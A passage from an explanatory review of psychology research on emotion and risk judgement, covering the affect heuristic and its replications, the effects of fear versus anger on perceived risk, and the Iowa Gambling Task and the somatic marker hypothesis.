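| Low risk | better | benefit rises | +0.74 |

The original results mostly fitted the predictions. After the low-risk passage on nuclear power, for instance, average judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and average judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. With three technologies and four kinds of passage there were 12 such pairs of changes. Finucane and colleagues divided each average change by its standard error and correlated the two sets of results, which gave −.75. (Efendić and colleagues put the original figure at −.74, with a 95% confidence interval from −.92 to −.30.)

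This correlation describes group averages, and individual students' ratings moved together much less consistently. The passage moved the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in under a quarter of all trials. The effect is a real tendency, about twice as common as its opposite, but many people didn't show it.

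Efendić and colleagues preregistered their replication and used the original passages with 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom. The correlations were −.87 and −.84. The main result held in a statistical model that accounted for each person rating several technologies. The American participants also reported how pleasant and how activated they felt. The link between the two technology ratings was slightly stronger in people who felt better, but how activated they felt made no clear difference. They were describing their general mood, not their feelings about nuclear power or natural gas.

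One of the four predictions failed. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits considerably lower, but they did not rate its risks higher. The original data also showed signs of this, as the low-benefit passages on nuclear power and food preservatives did not have the predicted effect.

Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not affect people's feelings much. This is plausible, since their low-benefit passage on natural gas said that gas can't run a refrigerator motor, which is unlikely to upset anyone. But if they are right, people can change their minds about a technology's benefits without feeling differently about it, and the simple model, in which ratings of both risk and benefit come from the feeling, needs an exception. Efendić and colleagues also suggest that people may have some sense that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.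 The low-benefit passage on nuclear power may have encouraged this thought. It described nuclear plants as a small and replaceable source of electricity, and fewer plants would mean less risk to the country as a whole.

### Whether people answered the question that was asked

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, accepts the results but doubts that they show a heuristic. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he describes the affect heuristic as "more like a miscommunication", arguing that people often take a question about facts as a question about whether something is good. Someone who says a country is the freest in its region usually wants the listener to think well of it, and listeners know this. So when a survey asks how beneficial food preservatives are to society, some people may take "beneficial" to mean "beneficial on balance", or simply "good". Information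 about risks would then be directly relevant to their answer.

This would also explain the effect of time pressure, because hurried people have less time to notice exactly what the question is. It fits the results of Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* as well. They asked Swedish adults to rate 64 everyday activities, from skydiving and buying stocks to drinking tea. Of these adults, 195 rated only the risks, 193 rated only the benefits, and 187 rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −.85 in the group that rated both and −.86 between the two groups that rated only one.

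The separate ratings rule out the idea that people link risk and benefit only because a questionnaire puts them side by side, or because they want their answers to look consistent. Byrnes's reading remains possible, since someone who sees only the question about benefits can still take it to mean "good on balance".

In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students a set of ability tests. The inverse link was weaker in students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three trick questions that include the one about the bat and the ball. The correlation between test score and a weaker link was .44, or .32 after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. Working memory made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that the link comes from a first reaction that some people stop to check, but those people presumably also check what the question means,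 which could explain the results too. With only 41 students, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to .57.

Byrnes's second proposal is that the mind forms concepts by grouping things that resemble each other, and that valence is one of the features it uses, along with how things look and smell. By "valence" he means the brain's running assessment of a thought as good or bad, which is somewhat broader than felt pleasure. This proposal doesn't depend on anyone misreading a question. Words like "pest" and "roadblock" openly include a bad valence, while other words include a valence less openly. For example, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion, because to them it doesn't seem to belong with the others.

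"Risky" could work in the same way. If a person mostly dislikes the things they call risky, a technology they dislike will seem to belong among those things, even when they are trying to answer honestly. This differs subtly from the affect heuristic, in which a feeling stands in for an estimate of risk that the person hasn't made. On Byrnes's proposal, the feeling is part of what "risky" means to that person, so thinking carefully about the question would not remove it entirely.

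Both of Byrnes's proposals predict that feelings will matter less when a question leaves less room for them, for example when it asks for a number of deaths. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) describes an early survey that gives some evidence for this. People thought nuclear power caused the fewest deaths a year of the hazards in the survey, yet they rated it the riskiest. They may have had a good reason, since a reactor can kill nobody for decades and then kill a great many people at once. Still, they evidently didn't base both answers on the same feeling, or the answers would have agreed.

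### Attitudes, inferences and memories

The halo effect is an older name for something very similar. People who have a good overall impression of someone tend to rate that person highly on specific qualities, including ones they know nothing about. Finucane and colleagues accept the resemblance, and Byrnes treats the two as the same thing. But a halo only requires an overall evaluation, which doesn't have to be a feeling. Someone who decided years ago to oppose nuclear power could rate it as risky and useless just by remembering that decision, without feeling anything at the time. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure the feeling separately from the attitude, and neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendić and colleagues did so.

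People may also infer one attribute from the other. Finucane and colleagues assumed that a passage about risk gives no logical basis for a conclusion about benefit, but this seems too strong. A safe technology can be used more widely and so do more good. If a country depends heavily on a technology, one might reasonably guess that engineers have made it fairly safe. The step from "not very useful" to "dangerous" is harder to justify, and people in the replication didn't take it. Reasoned inference therefore explains the failed prediction better than the affect heuristic does. It explains the time-pressure experiment less well, since people should reason this way less when they are hurried.

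In an exploratory analysis, Efendić and colleagues found that the passages affected the second rating largely through the change in the first, as we would expect if people reasoned from the first to the second. But a passage that stirs more feeling should also move both ratings further, so the analysis doesn't rule out affect. Efendić and colleagues say that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings produce the effect.

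People may also dislike things because they think them risky. Sander van der Linden points out in *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* (2014) that much of the research assumes that feelings drive perceived risk rather than the reverse. This assumption is hard to check when researchers only correlate ratings of liking with ratings of risk, as Alhakami and Slovic did.

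People may also judge risks from memory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is known as the availability heuristic. To compare this with affect, Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students which of two causes of death kills more people. They tried to predict each answer from the number of deaths of each kind the student could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and separately from how much dread each cause evoked. Recall predicted the answers better. Dread did relatively better when the students judged which cause they were at higher risk of dying from, or how much public money should go towards saving one person from it.

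Efendić (2021) tested this comparison in an experiment, reported in an article also called *How do People Judge Risk?*. For each of 11 causes of death, 143 Americans tried to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died from it. For some causes they also saw a disturbing picture, such as a photograph of a car crash. They gave higher estimates of the number of deaths when asked for eight people, whether or not there was a picture. Efendić's analysis suggests that this was partly because the recalled deaths made people feel worse, which raised their estimates. If so, memory and affect are successive steps in one process rather than competing explanations.

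The comparison between them was not very even. The pictures lowered people's feelings only from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, so they provided a weak test of affect. The recall task was also flawed, because in over 60% of cases people couldn't think of anyone. For them, being asked for eight deaths may have mainly suggested that such deaths are common.

### Liking and the true level of risk

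Neither Finucane and colleagues nor the researchers who repeated or extended their work had true risk scores to compare with participants' ratings. Their results therefore can't show directly whether people who go by their feelings judge risks better or worse than people who don't.

Risk and benefit ratings can be inversely related without anyone having made a mistake. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together assumes that societies get rid of things that are dangerous and useless, but cigarettes are still on sale. If the imaginary list at the start of this section had contained as many dangerous, useless things as it did things of each other kind, the correlation would have been zero, and with more of them it would have been negative. The Swedish list included cocaine, ecstasy and shoplifting at one end and reading, resting and drinking water at the other. In the student sample,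 ecstasy scored 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit on a seven-point scale, while water scored 1.67 and 6.04. Those ratings look about right, and ratings like them can produce much of a strong inverse correlation.

The experiments with passages give some indirect evidence of error. In the replication, people who read about high risks lowered their ratings of benefit by about one point, and people who read about low risks raised theirs by about three quarters of a point. The passages were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with similar views. Whatever the true benefit is, at least one group moved away from it. This could have happened through feelings or through inferences from one-sided information, so it doesn't show that affect caused the error.

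In a 1999 survey that Slovic and colleagues describe, British toxicologists quickly rated how good or bad 30 chemical items were, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. This is the closest thing to a test with a known right answer, because one might expect toxicologists to rate every risk as tiny at such low doses. But 95 of the 97 tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated as worse, and the median correlation between goodness and risk was −.50.

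So expertise doesn't remove the link, and here at least the researchers measured liking separately from risk. But a toxicologist's "bad" for benzene may reflect much knowledge of what benzene does to people. Some toxicologists also believe that certain carcinogens have no safe dose, which would give them a reason to rate even a trace of benzene as riskier than a trace of aspirin.

Byrnes argues more generally that likes and dislikes can serve as evidence, because good qualities tend to occur together. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres too, so someone who knows nothing else about the tyres would do better to go by this impression than to guess. How much better depends on the subject. Pachur and colleagues checked this for causes of death, using official statistics. The number of deaths a person could recall among people they knew was a clearly better guide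 to which cause kills more people than how much dread each cause evoked.

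## Fear and anger: what the third dimension adds

Fear and anger have similar valence and arousal but differ in dominance, so comparing them is a good test of whether valence and arousal alone can predict a judgement. If they can, frightened and angry people should judge alike.

Most research on mood and judgement before 2000 considered only valence. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories meant to put them in a good or a bad mood, then asked how many people die each year from causes such as heart attacks. People who read the depressing stories gave higher estimates. If valence alone explains this effect, fear and anger should both make the world seem more dangerous, because both are unpleasant.

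### The appraisal-tendency account

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on judgement. They based this prediction on appraisals, the interpretations of a situation that go with an emotion. In a 1985 study, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth had asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate them on six dimensions: pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, attention and effort. Anger went with certainty about what had happened, a sense of control, and the belief that someone else was responsible. Fear went with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances determined what happened.

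According to Lerner and Keltner, an emotion also inclines people to interpret later events, even unrelated ones, in the same way as the event that caused it. Suppose a driver cuts in front of a cyclist. The cyclist knows what happened, blames the driver and wants to do something about it. If a survey then asks the cyclist to estimate their chances of a heart attack, they will give a low figure because the future also seems predictable and manageable. Someone who has just heard an unexplained noise downstairs at night will give a higher figure because the future seems uncertain and beyond their control.

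They chose risk for their first test because certainty and control resemble two things that affect how risky a hazard seems. Slovic and others had found that people rate a hazard as riskier if it seems unknown or if they dread it, and that dread comes partly from feeling unable to control the hazard.

Lerner and Keltner expect the inclination to last only until the person has dealt with the problem behind the emotion, even if the person still feels angry. In a 1999 experiment they describe, people who were angry about a crime became harsher in unrelated cases only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. If Lerner and Keltner are right, the feeling alone is not enough to change a judgement.

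### People prone to fear or anger

Lerner and Keltner first tested 97 students in California without trying to change how they felt. The students filled in questionnaires about how easily they became frightened, anxious or angry. In what looked like a separate study, they then estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 12 causes, such as strokes and floods, after being told that 50,000 die in car accidents. More fearful students gave higher estimates, and angrier students gave lower ones.

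Students prone to fear were often prone to anger too (the correlation was .48), so the researchers examined each emotion while holding the other constant. With this adjustment, the correlation with perceived risk was about .24 for fear and −.20 for anger. Without it, the published figures imply a correlation of only about −.10 for anger, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 97.

It is also unclear how angry the students were when they made their estimates. At the start of the session, fear-prone students felt clearly more afraid than those not prone to fear, but the difference in anger between anger-prone students and those not prone to anger was only borderline significant. The study therefore links risk judgements more clearly to an angry temperament than to a feeling of anger.

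Lerner and Keltner followed this with four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one, 75 students considered two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Fear-prone students leaned towards the certain option and anger-prone students towards the gamble. In another study, 601 students rated how likely they were, compared with other people, to experience events such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack before 50. Fearful students were pessimistic, whereas angry students were about as optimistic as happy ones.

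A third study, of 118 students, found a larger gap between fearful and angry people when it was unclear how certain or controllable an event was. This fits the appraisal-tendency account, since an emotion can influence people's judgement more when an event is open to interpretation.

In the fourth study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger and found the same difference in optimism, which is evidence that the emotions caused it. They also found that control mediated the effect, meaning that the data fitted a chain in which the emotion changed people's sense of control, which in turn changed their optimism. Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, say that both control and certainty played this role, but Lerner and Keltner claimed it only for control in their 2001 paper. The mediation result is also weaker evidence than the induction, because people who feel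 optimistic for some other reason may report more control as a result.

A stronger test is to change the appraisal and see whether the effect of the emotion changes. Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013) did this for driving in *Focusing on appraisals*. They first found that anger lowered people's perception of driving risks and fear raised it. In three further studies they had people reappraise, and concluded that appraisals explained why the two emotions had opposite effects.

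### A national experiment after 11 September 2001

The largest of the early experiments took place in people's homes. Lerner and three colleagues describe it in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). They studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, participants first answered questions nine days after the September 11 attacks, on televisions connected to the internet. About eight weeks later, half received real news reports chosen to frighten them, and the other half received reports chosen to anger them.

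People in the fear group then rated the risks of terrorism higher than people in the anger group did. The same pattern appeared for the fear and anger that people already felt. Women gave higher risk estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

Because people were randomly assigned to the reports, the reports caused the difference between the groups, but they may have done so by informing people as well as by stirring emotions. A frightening report about terrorism may contain good reasons to expect another attack. But Lerner and Tiedens write that the anger reports also affected how likely people thought they were to have everyday misfortunes such as catching the flu. This counts against information as the whole explanation, since news of terrorism contains no information about such misfortunes. By contrast, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in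 *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to the same sample's judgements of terror risks but not of routine ones.

The experiment covered both integral and incidental affect, because anger about terrorism is integral to a question about terrorism but incidental to one about flu.

Comparing fear with anger can't show whether anger lowers perceived risk, fear raises it, or both. A follow-up a year later, which Lerner and Tiedens summarise, included a neutral condition. Angry people gave lower risk estimates than both frightened and neutral people, so anger itself seems to lower perceived risk.

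The effect may even have made people more accurate, by lowering estimates that were far too high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people had put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Even the lower figure would have meant that attacks directly affected more than 50 million people.

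Anger can also make people too optimistic. Lerner and Tiedens point out that chronically angry people are more likely than others to have heart trouble and to divorce, yet in the 2001 studies they rated themselves as less likely than average to experience either. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the terrorism experiment, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that officials who let themselves become angry may overestimate the chances that anti-terror programmes will succeed.

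### A larger replication

Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the four 2001 studies with 780 American online workers. They had some reason to doubt the original results, since two of the reported p values were .055 and .08. They left out the fourth study, which induced emotions, so their results concern people's usual emotional tendencies and can't establish cause.

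Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them, compared with other workers of the same age and sex. They also chose between two programmes for dealing with a pandemic, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome. The table gives the simple correlations for anger and fear, and the regression weights for each with the other emotion and happiness held constant. The weights are converted here to standard deviations.

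| Outcome | Anger, simple | Anger, adjusted | Fear, simple | Fear, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism overall | −.15 | .13 | −.39 | −.20 |
| Expecting good events | .06 | .27 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Expecting to avoid bad events | −.28 | −.09 | −.36 | −.16 |
| Preferring the risky programme | .10 | .18 | −.03 | −.05 |

Overall, angrier people were more pessimistic, as a valence-only account predicts. But they were also more fearful and less happy, and after controlling for these differences, angrier people tended to be slightly more optimistic. This supports the appraisal-tendency account as a claim about what anger contributes by itself. However, because angrier people also tend to be less happy, pessimism is the better prediction when all that is known about someone is that they are prone to anger.

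The positive weight also comes entirely from good events. Angrier people thought they were relatively likely to double their income or appear in the newspaper, but also to have a car accident or develop cancer, even after the adjustment. Anger therefore went with pessimism about actual dangers, the opposite of what Lerner and Keltner found for causes of death.

Lerner and Tiedens hold that anger makes people optimistic only about themselves, and they describe an experiment in which angry people expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad people did. This view can't reconcile the two results, because the estimates of deaths were about the whole country and the replication asked people about themselves. A better explanation may be that anger-prone people really do lead riskier lives, as Lerner and Keltner note, and that some of the online workers knew this from experience.

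Mixing good and bad events also complicates the finding about ambiguity. When Lu and colleagues used their participants' own ratings of how certain and controllable the events were, anger had an adjusted weight of about .25 for ambiguous events and .02 for the rest. However, six of the seven ambiguous events were good, compared with five of the other 16, so the result may reflect whether the events were good or bad rather than how ambiguous they were.

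Hope provided a new test because Smith and Ellsworth's scheme classes it as pleasant but low in certainty and control, so hopeful people should resemble fearful people when they judge ambiguous events. Instead, more hopeful people were more optimistic, with a simple correlation of .43. This fits an account based on valence. But the questionnaire measured hope partly as a sense of being able to reach one's goals, so people who scored high on it probably felt in control. If they did, an account based on control would also predict their optimism.

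Chambers (2024) titled the editorial recommendation for the replication *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. "Mixed" seems fair for the studies of temperament. The experiments that induced emotions remain the better evidence for the account, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat them.

### From risk estimates to risky choices

A person can think something is dangerous and do it anyway, so an effect on risk estimates needn't carry over to choices. The disease and pandemic problems state the probabilities and leave people nothing to estimate. If anger leads someone to choose the gamble in these problems, it must affect something else, such as how willing they are to leave the result to chance.

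In the replication, anger was weakly related to choosing the gamble, while fear was not clearly related to choosing the safe option. The original finding for fear may have been a chance result in a sample of 75. But a single question about an imaginary pandemic is a crude measure of caution.

Experiments with real stakes give some evidence that anger affects risk taking. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes one by Tamar Kugler and colleagues, in which people made to feel angry took more risks in a gambling task than people made to feel afraid. *In touch with our emotions, finally* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) presents Lerner and Rebecca Ferrer's research on a computerised gambling game as a case in which anger turned out well, at least for men. As with the terrorism estimates, whether anger helps depends on whether the situation rewards taking more risk or less.

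What valence alone predicts about choices is less obvious. *Chasing emotional losses* (Bennett, Fulton and Forbes, 2024) links negative feelings to more risk seeking, both between people and within the same person over time. If bad feelings make dangers seem larger, they should make people cautious, but people who feel bad may gamble in the hope of feeling better, even if they think the odds are poor.

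### Dominance, control and certainty

None of these studies used Mehrabian and Russell's dominance scale. They are relevant to dominance only because it resembles, imperfectly, the appraisal of control.

Dominance is a person's own sense of control. Lerner and Keltner define control as the degree to which a person, rather than the situation, seems to have caused events, and that person can be someone else. A man mugged at gunpoint feels powerless, so his dominance is low, even though control in their sense is high because a person caused the event. Lerner and Tiedens add that angry people believe they can still influence the situation. This belief is much closer to dominance, and it is a more plausible source of optimism, since knowing that a person caused the last misfortune gives little reason to expect a better future.

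Even if control is a reading of events and not a feeling, as Russell held, people can get that reading from the emotion. In a 1993 study, Keltner, Ellsworth and Kari Edwards arranged some participants' faces into angry or sad expressions without telling them why. Participants given sad expressions later blamed circumstances more, while those given angry ones tended to blame people. No prior belief about an event had made them angry or sad. However, anger and sadness differ in arousal as well as control, so the study does not isolate the third dimension.

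Certainty is harder to fit into the PAD model. A prisoner who has just received a death sentence and a patient waiting to hear whether a tumour is malignant may both feel terrible, agitated and powerless. Their three scores would then be much the same, but only the prisoner knows what will happen. Ratings in the replication also show that an event's certainty and controllability can differ. Across the 23 events, the two ratings correlated at .53. People rated catching a venereal disease as one of the most controllable events, but not as one of the most certain.

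Anger involves more control and more certainty than fear, so comparing angry and frightened people can't show which of these two dimensions causes a difference in their judgements. Certainty may matter more for how people think than for what they conclude. In an experiment that Lerner and Tiedens describe, angry people relied more than worried people on superficial features of a message and paid less attention to the quality of its arguments. Happy people also tend to think less carefully than sad people. Both anger and happiness involve a sense of certainty, which may make further thought seem unnecessary. Valence can't explain their similar effects, since anger is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant.

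Most of emotion's power to predict optimism comes from valence. In the replication, happiness accounts for about 21% of the differences in people's optimism, and adding fear and anger raises this only to about 24%. Happiness accounts for less than 1% of the differences in the pandemic choice, and all three emotions together account for about 3%. Arousal adds nothing to the contrast between fear and anger, although it may matter for sadness. Felt control is the best candidate for explaining why anger and fear sometimes have opposite effects, so dominance is worth measuring when people are upset. But its contribution is small, and a researcher who wants to know how carefully those people will think would have to ask about certainty separately.

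## The Iowa Gambling Task: bodily signals before knowledge

Most of the evidence so far depends on people's reports of how they feel. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Iowa used a more direct measure, recording how much people sweated during a card game. They concluded that the body reacts to a bad choice before the player knows it is bad. If so, at least the bodily part of a feeling comes before the judgement and may help to produce it.

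### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The research began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a man known as EVR, or Elliot, who had lost this region on both sides of the brain after a tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that Elliot scored normally or better on tests of working memory, attention and social knowledge. Yet he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

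In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) writes that such patients also showed little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. He and his colleagues tested this with neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. They measured skin conductance responses, brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance that occur when a person sweats and are a common sign of arousal. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain responded to the disturbing pictures, but the ventromedial patients did not. The patients did respond to loud noises and to taking a deep breath, so their sweat glands worked.

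Damasio inferred that the patients chose badly because they had lost these emotional reactions. But the same injury could have caused both problems separately, so he needed a theory of how emotion helps people choose and a way to test it.

### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

A somatic marker is a learned bodily reaction, or the brain's representation of one, that tags an option as good or bad. Suppose a woman goes into business with a charming man who cheats her. When she finds out, her stomach tightens and her heart races. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state, which can bring the state back but is not a record of the state itself.

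Years later, another charming man offers her a partnership. As she recalls relevant facts and imagines how the venture might turn out, the stored link reactivates the old reaction, with the help of emotional centres such as the amygdala. This can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", her stomach tightens and her brain registers the change. In the "as-if body loop", her stomach doesn't tighten, but the brain areas that represent the body behave as if it had. Damasio thinks the as-if loop may be more common.

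The reaction marks the imagined outcome as bad because the two occur together. If she notices the reaction, she has a gut feeling against the offer. If she doesn't, it may still bias her, perhaps by changing the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. Either way, she can discard some options early and reason carefully about the rest. Without somatic markers, her options would all seem about equally good, and she would have to compare them by logic alone. Damasio says this is slow and prone to error, like the decisions of many of his patients.

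On Herbert Simon's recognition account, by contrast, a familiar situation brings back an answer and not a bodily state.

### The four decks

The Iowa group designed its gambling task to reproduce the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and try to win as much as they can by taking cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

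| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one | $250 | +$250 |

The expected value of a card is the amount it wins minus the chance of a penalty times the average penalty:

- Deck A: 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25
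- Deck B: 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25
- Deck C: 50 − 0.5 × 50 = +$25
- Deck D: 50 − 0.1 × 250 = +$25

Decks A and B are therefore bad in the long run, even though each card wins twice as much. Someone who took all 100 cards from these decks would expect to lose $2,500, more than the loan.

Damasio reports that 44 healthy people tried all the decks, gradually moved to C and D, and had settled on them about halfway through. Six ventromedial patients kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. When the researchers repeated the game with skin conductance recordings, healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated after they lost money, but not before they chose.

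Damasio argues that players have to sense which decks are risky because they can't calculate it. He asked people with excellent memories and high IQs to keep track aloud, and even they couldn't give the net result for each deck. But players don't need the exact figure to avoid a deck, and remembering that they once lost $1,250 on deck B may be enough.

### Choosing well before knowing why

The group's best-known claim comes from an experiment that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published as *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six ventromedial patients played the game while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. The researchers stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players for all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about it.

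They used the answers to divide the game into periods. In the "pre-hunch" period, which began around card 10 after the first losses, players had no idea how the game worked. In the "hunch" period, from about card 50, they liked or disliked certain decks and guessed which were risky. In the "conceptual" period, from about card 80, they could explain which decks were bad and why. About 30% of the healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still played well, while half of the patients reached it and kept choosing badly.

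In the hunch period, players had what most people would call a gut feeling. The researchers reported that even before this period, when healthy players couldn't yet say anything useful about the game, they were sweating more before drawing from the bad decks and beginning to prefer the good ones. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

The evidence for this was weak. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that the early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, point out that the difference in sweating was not significant either. Ten players are too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the effect might still have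 been real, but the experiment didn't establish it.

### Asking players what they know

Open questions can miss a lot of what people know. A player with a half-formed idea may not mention it, and a bored player may give a short answer. Maia and McClelland therefore wrote a more detailed questionnaire. At each pause, players rated every deck and estimated its average result, how much it paid, how often it carried a loss and how large the average loss was. Finally, they named the deck they would choose if they could draw from only one for the rest of the game.

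The researchers could calculate an implied value for each deck from a player's separate estimates of wins and losses. If a player thought that deck B paid $100 a card and took $1,500 on one card in ten, its implied value would be 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −$50. The true figure is −$25, but the estimate is close enough to show that the deck is worth avoiding.

Twenty students answered the detailed questions and another 20 answered the original open ones. The two groups played about equally well. Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had given that player the best average results so far. Decks A and B look best early in the game, since deck B pays out several times before its first big loss, so a player who prefers deck B then is following the evidence.

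At every pause, including the one after 20 cards, most players who answered the detailed questions could identify one of the best decks. Their answers tended to show this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. Players who chose well could nearly always give estimates that justified the choice. Only two players ever chose well without giving at least partly correct estimates. One of them was playing at random, and the other gave sound reasons in words. The group that answered the open questions reproduced the significant results of the 1997 study, so Maia and McClelland's players probably didn't just understand the game better than the Iowa players.

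This is good evidence that the open questions had missed conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it doesn't show that players used this knowledge to choose. Players might have worked out their estimates only when someone asked, while something else guided their play. One reason to take this possibility seriously, which Fernie and Tunney mention, is that patients with amnesia can learn to choose well in the task despite having trouble consciously remembering earlier events, as long as the delay between choice and result is not too long.

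Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, accept that players can tell good decks from bad after 20 cards, but think this early awareness is itself a gut feeling. A player who gives deck A a low rating may be reporting a dislike of it rather than a conclusion from its wins and losses. The paper also describes a version of the task that takes about a twenty-fifth of the usual time and leaves little time for reasoning, yet produces similar play.

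Fernie and Tunney's findings give this interpretation some support. They asked 16 people the detailed questions. On average, these players rated C and D above A and B, but they gave nearly all the decks negative ratings. By the end of the game, their estimates of each deck's average result were unrelated to the results they had received. They knew which decks were better but not by how much, as we would expect if they were relying on an overall feeling.

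But a rough memory of wins and losses could have the same effect. Someone who remembers repeatedly losing their winnings on deck A has a reason to avoid it, even without an exact figure. Conscious thought also seems to contribute to good play. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to keep a string of digits in mind did worse on a harder version of the task and developed weaker skin responses before choosing.

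### The Iowa group's reply

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their critics had focused on the wrong claim. The important point, they wrote, was that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not those people also know what they are doing. They took their main evidence from patients whose intellect was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. The gambling task was further support, for instance because it showed that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They also welcomed the finding that healthy players know more than they act on, because somatic markers could explain how people come to act on what they know.

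Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat from earlier statements that emphasised unconscious signals, and the title of the 1997 article supports their reading. Healthy players can also choose a deck they think is worse without any emotion being missing, since they may be trying it again to learn more about it.

If healthy players sweat because they know a deck is bad, patients who know this should sweat too, but they don't. Maia and McClelland answer that the injury may disconnect knowledge from both choices and bodily reactions. The missing skin response would then be a second symptom of the injury rather than the cause of the bad choices.

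Maia and McClelland also suggest that the patients have trouble giving up an option that used to pay. Because decks A and B pay well at first, players learn to favour them and then have to stop. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Ventromedial patients then played about as well as healthy people.

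Bechara and colleagues answer that people need an emotional signal to stop doing something that used to pay, so their hypothesis predicts the difficulty. They add that many ventromedial patients do very well on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. But the reordered decks were just as uncertain as the originals and had the same long-run payoffs. If people need somatic markers to choose well under uncertainty, patients without them should still have done badly.

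The Iowa group also designed a version of the game in which the good decks carry large immediate penalties and even larger later rewards, and the patients did badly on that too. This counts against the idea that the patients are simply too attracted to large wins. It doesn't rule out trouble with changing course, because the decks that are better in the long run may again look worse at first.

### What the skin response tracks

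A somatic marker has to mark an option as good or bad, but skin conductance mainly reflects arousal and is a poor guide to valence. A player who sweats before taking a card from deck A may be dreading a loss, hoping for a win or just paying close attention.

Results from the bad decks also vary more. A card from deck B usually wins $100 but sometimes leaves the player $1,150 worse off. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is $375 for deck B and only $75 for deck D. Players might therefore sweat because the stakes are high, whether or not the deck is bad.

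Ian Tomb and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players still chose mostly from the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that the skin response could be a positive marker in this version and a negative one in the original. That is possible, but a player could not then tell from sweating alone whether to take a card or avoid it, and Damasio's group had not found another bodily signal that distinguished the two.

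Some players also learn the game without the expected skin response. Dunn and colleagues describe a study in which Eveline Crone and colleagues gave a modified version to 96 students and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players had stronger skin responses before choosing from the bad decks, although the moderate players also learned to choose well. Damasio would predict a link between the response and good play, but the moderate players' results suggest that people can do reasonably well without it. The good players may also have sweated more because they understood the risks better.

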